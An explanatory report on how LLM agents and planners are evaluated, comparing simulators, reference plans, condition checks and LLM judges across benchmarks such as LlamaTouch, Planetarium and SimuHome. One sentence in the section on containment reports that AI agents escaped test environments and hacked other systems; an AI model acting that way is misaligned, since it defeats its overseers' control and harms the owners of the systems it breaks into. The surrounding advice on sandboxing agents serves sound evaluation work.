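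Testers can avoid writing a transition model by running existing software. *LlamaTouch* (2024), a test of agents that operate phones, runs real Android apps. Six of the researchers recorded themselves doing 496 tasks in 57 apps, then marked the conditions that showed each task was complete, such as the text "Your cart is empty". They marked 1,379 conditions, about 2.8 per task.

When a transition model is necessary, an LLM can draft it, but people still have to check it. In *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark for LLM-written PDDL models, an LLM checking such models for errors was right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and found 45% of the faulty ones. Newer LLMs may do better, but testers should measure their accuracy before relying on them.

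### Running time and repeatability

Checking an offline plan in a symbolic simulator takes very little time. Online tests are slower because the agent has to respond after every action. Based on the average times Seo and colleagues report for each type of request, running the 600 episodes one after another would take about 3.3 hours with GPT-4.1 and 13.7 hours with GPT-5.1. Both models use the same simulator, so most of the difference probably comes from GPT-5.1 spending longer on reasoning. Fast-forwarding keeps these times down, since a test that depended on a two-hour washing cycle would take two hours in a real home.

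Seo and colleagues' simulator is also deterministic, whereas live services can give a different result each time. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), a paper on an IBM model, found that tests using real web services were brittle because the services were sometimes unavailable or limited the number of calls. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of data formats for agents, left out the Berkeley leaderboard's live categories because the services' responses change over time, and kept about 2,040 tasks with deterministic grading.

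Phone apps change too, so *LlamaTouch* accepts a screen that is similar enough to the recorded one, then checks the marked conditions on it. This allows for a new advertisement or a different list of products, but it can also cause false accepts.

### Keeping the agent contained

Comparing an agent's answer with a stored one carries little risk because nothing runs. A symbolic simulator is also fairly safe, since an action like "delete the file" only changes a fact in a list. A software sandbox runs real commands, so the tester has to restrict the agent's network access, keep real passwords and accounts out of its reach, and watch what it does. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

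This adds to the cost of the most realistic simulators. Cutting off the network makes an agent easier to contain but rules out tasks that need the live web.

### The same phone runs, scored four ways

The most direct way to compare the methods is to apply both to the same outputs. *LlamaTouch* did this with four phone agents. It scored each run by exact match with a recorded action sequence, by a looser match that allowed extra actions between the recorded ones, by whether it met the marked conditions, and by human review.

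Human reviewers judged about 6% of the runs successful, or about 30 of the 496 tasks per agent. Both kinds of action matching missed almost all of these successes, while the condition checks caught 79% of them. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) describes the same pattern in other work. Human reviewers often pass more runs than action matching does, because annotators can't list every route through an app.

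All three automatic methods agreed with the reviewers on more than 90% of runs on average, but a grader that marked every run as a failure would have agreed on 94%.

The condition checks also made errors. They passed 8.67% of runs, or about 43 per agent, but only about 30 runs per agent had succeeded. At least 13 of those passes were wrong, or about 19 if the checks caught 79% of the real successes. *LlamaTouch* describes the 8.67% as close to the human result, but false accepts and false rejects partly cancelled out in that total. These were weak agents from 2024, and a stronger agent would have fewer failures that the checks could pass by mistake.

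### Action definitions that work without matching

Li, Zhao and colleagues also gave LLM-written action definitions two scores, one for how closely they matched the human-written ones (F1) and one for how often a planner found a plan with them. All figures are percentages.

| Model | VirtualHome: match (F1) | VirtualHome: planner finds a plan | BEHAVIOR: match (F1) | BEHAVIOR: planner finds a plan |
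|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.1 | 91.9 | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0 | 0.7 | 42.1 | 41.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.9 | 80.5 | 67.9 | 82.0 |

In VirtualHome, Gemini's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's definitions scored only four points apart on how well they matched the reference, but the planner succeeded with nearly all of Gemini's and almost none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Gemini's definitions matched the reference better on BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome, but the planner succeeded with them less than half as often.

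For example, the kitchen's four actions have 13 preconditions and effects in total, so leaving out any one of them gives an F1 of 0.96. If the missing item is the effect "robot holds the object", the robot can never put anything in the cupboard, and the planner finds no plan. If it is the precondition that the gripper must be empty to open the cupboard, the planner easily finds a plan, but it might be plan C, which fails in the real kitchen.

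Li, Zhao and colleagues also warn that, in their own test, a plan the planner finds may not be feasible in the actual environment. They found that LLMs tended to list too few object states as preconditions and too many as effects, which makes planning too easy. The LLMs did the reverse with spatial relations, which makes planning too hard. So Gemini's 91.9% doesn't show that its definitions were right. A better test would run the planner's plans in the original simulator.

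### What similarity adds to a failed verdict

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, first posted in 2025, now covers 10,521 plans that eight LLMs wrote between June and September 2026. The researchers ran each plan in VAL up to its first impossible action and compared it with the closest of five stored plans, some of which were longer than necessary.

They call the share of a plan that runs before its first failure ($k/T$ in the earlier notation) the "last executable action". It was zero, meaning the first action failed, for 39% of all plans and 58% of the invalid ones. On average, 3.55 actions ran per plan, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions.

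A simulator is enough to find this. Similarity adds an estimate of how much of a failing plan would have to change. Three LLMs had the same success rate in a domain about satellites:

| Model | Valid | Fully executable | Average edits to reach the stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 97% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 54% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 74% | 13.3 |

Claude's plans ran to the end more often than Gemini's but needed more edits to match a stored plan. A pass or fail verdict does not show this difference, and the execution rate alone would suggest that Claude's failures were milder. However, the number of edits is only an upper bound on the distance to a valid plan, because another valid plan may be closer than any of the five stored ones.

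Measuring similarity also showed a change between generations of models. The researchers tried to repair invalid plans by rotating the order of the actions, renaming objects consistently and keeping the parts that agreed with the stored plan. On the shortest problems in two domains, this raised the success rate by 27.6% for the 2025 LLMs but only 11.1% for the 2026 ones. The older models seem to have written more plans with the right pattern but the wrong names or order.

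The study left out 5,479 of 16,000 attempts because they timed out or produced no readable plan, so its success rates cover only the remaining plans. The overall score, which combines similarity with the result of the attempted repair, depends heavily on the stored plan. For the larger Blocksworld problems, the same LLM plans scored an average of 0.73 when the researchers used a single optimal plan and 0.43 when they chose among five. One likely reason is that the selection rule rewards the number of shared actions, which can favour a longer stored plan.

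### Running a plan for the wrong task

A simulator can establish that a plan reaches a goal, but not that the goal is what the user asked for. This matters when an LLM translates a request into PDDL and a planner produces the plan. If the LLM omits the condition that the cupboard must be closed, the planner can return a plan that leaves it open, and the validator will pass it.

*Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for such translations, therefore compares each PDDL problem with a reference after checking that a planner can solve it. The comparison accepts different ways of writing the same problem. Far more of the LLMs' translations were solvable than correct.

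Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured the disagreement in both directions. They accepted a translation if it was well formed, a planner solved it, VAL passed the plan, and an LLM critic judged the translation faithful to the text. They separately tested whether the translation matched the reference, ignoring object names.

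- On problems with time or changing quantities, up to 66.7% of translations passed the first test but didn't match the reference.
- On one set of simpler problems, 19.3% matched the reference but failed the first test.

The 66.7% is an upper limit on wrong acceptances, since a translation can differ from the reference and still be correct. The 19.3% probably comes mostly from the critic, because a translation that matches the reference should also be solvable. When the researchers checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The critic had rejected eight of the 17 faithful translations in that sample.

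References can fail here too. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) examined 100 of *Planetarium*'s problems about robots painting floor tiles. In 58 of them, a faulty template had garbled the robots' positions and described a mirror image of the grid. Two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, translated this text faithfully and each scored 0 out of 58. On the other 42 problems, Haiku got 22 right and Sonnet got 40. The fault lasted because programs generated and graded the tasks, so nobody had to read the text.

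### Tasks without a testable result

Some requests have no result that a program can test. If a user asks a smart home to "make it cozy", the simulator can report the brightness and the temperature, but not whether the room feels cozy. Seo and colleagues note that the evaluation of Sasha, a system for requests like this, used surveys of people and automated relevance scores.

When a request is subjective, a tester can sometimes check something measurable instead. For "it feels sticky", Seo and colleagues check whether the humidity falls. This gives a clear result, but it passes any agent that lowers the humidity, even if the user would still be uncomfortable.

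Open-ended advice is harder to score because its value depends on what someone does with it, perhaps weeks later. A grader can check the facts and have experts or an LLM judge with written criteria rate the rest. A reference answer can help a judge spot omissions, but good advice may differ completely from it.

A simulator can test only part of how an agent deals with people. In a customer-service benchmark, the final database shows whether the agent sent the refund, but not whether a real customer would have understood the explanation or given up halfway through. No transition model specifies when a customer will lose patience, so people or an LLM judge still have to grade the conversation itself.

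### Dividing a task between graders

Many benchmarks combine grading methods, which works best when each grader handles the part it can check reliably. In SimuHome, the simulator grades requests that should change the home, such as dimming a light. An LLM judge grades the agent's answers to questions about the home and its responses to impossible requests. The judge grades most of the episodes, 350 of 600.

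The benchmark gives the judge the recorded reason why a request is impossible, so the judge only has to decide whether the agent found that reason and explained it. Seo and colleagues take the majority of three verdicts to reduce the variation between them. If each verdict were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. Three verdicts from the same model on the same text probably share many errors, so the real gain is smaller. The judge's agreement with people was 0.826 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

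Storing several answers works when the full list is short, as with the six meeting times that suit Harold and Patrick. *LlamaTouch* uses a looser reference. It keeps only the important conditions from a recorded run, so the agent can take any route that meets them in order.

A reference plan can also be used only to prove that a task is solvable, and one working plan is enough for that even if many others exist. *SMH-Bench* ran reference operations in the simulator to confirm that they reached the intended state, and revised or removed tasks that failed such checks. It then graded the agents' commands by the final state.

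### Matching first, running the rest

Another design first compares each plan with the reference and runs only the plans that don't match. Rosa and colleagues save work similarly within their reference comparison by checking whether the objects already have the same names before searching for a renaming that fits.

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 offline plans, one per task. Running a plan in the simulator takes 30 seconds, while comparing it with its reference takes almost no time. Of the 1,000 plans, 400 match their references exactly, but eight of those references are wrong. Of the other 600 plans, 350 are wrong, and the simulator passes 4% of wrong plans.

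| Method | Plans run | Time per agent | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | about 14 |
| Match first | 600 | 5 hours | 22 |
| Match first, with tested references | about 608 | about 5 hours | about 14 |

Comparing plans with a reference first, and simulating only those that don't match, takes 40% less time than simulating every plan. However, this method passes all eight plans that match a wrong reference, which the simulator would probably have caught. It also passes 14 of the 350 wrong plans that it does simulate, for a total of 22 false accepts.

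Running every reference once before the test removes the extra errors. If the simulator is deterministic and a reference has passed, an identical plan will also pass and doesn't need to be run. Testing the references takes 8 hours 20 minutes and the method saves about 3 hours 20 minutes per agent, so it saves time overall from the third agent onward.

The match has to be exact, though. In the kitchen example, a first stage that ignored the order of actions would pass plan C without running it. The method also saves little simulation for an online agent, which needs the simulator while it works.

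Checking plans against a reference answer before running the simulator saves more time when more plans match. In the *LlamaTouch* tests almost none did, so it would have saved almost no time. It saves the most on tasks with very few valid plans, where a reference answer alone would often have been enough.
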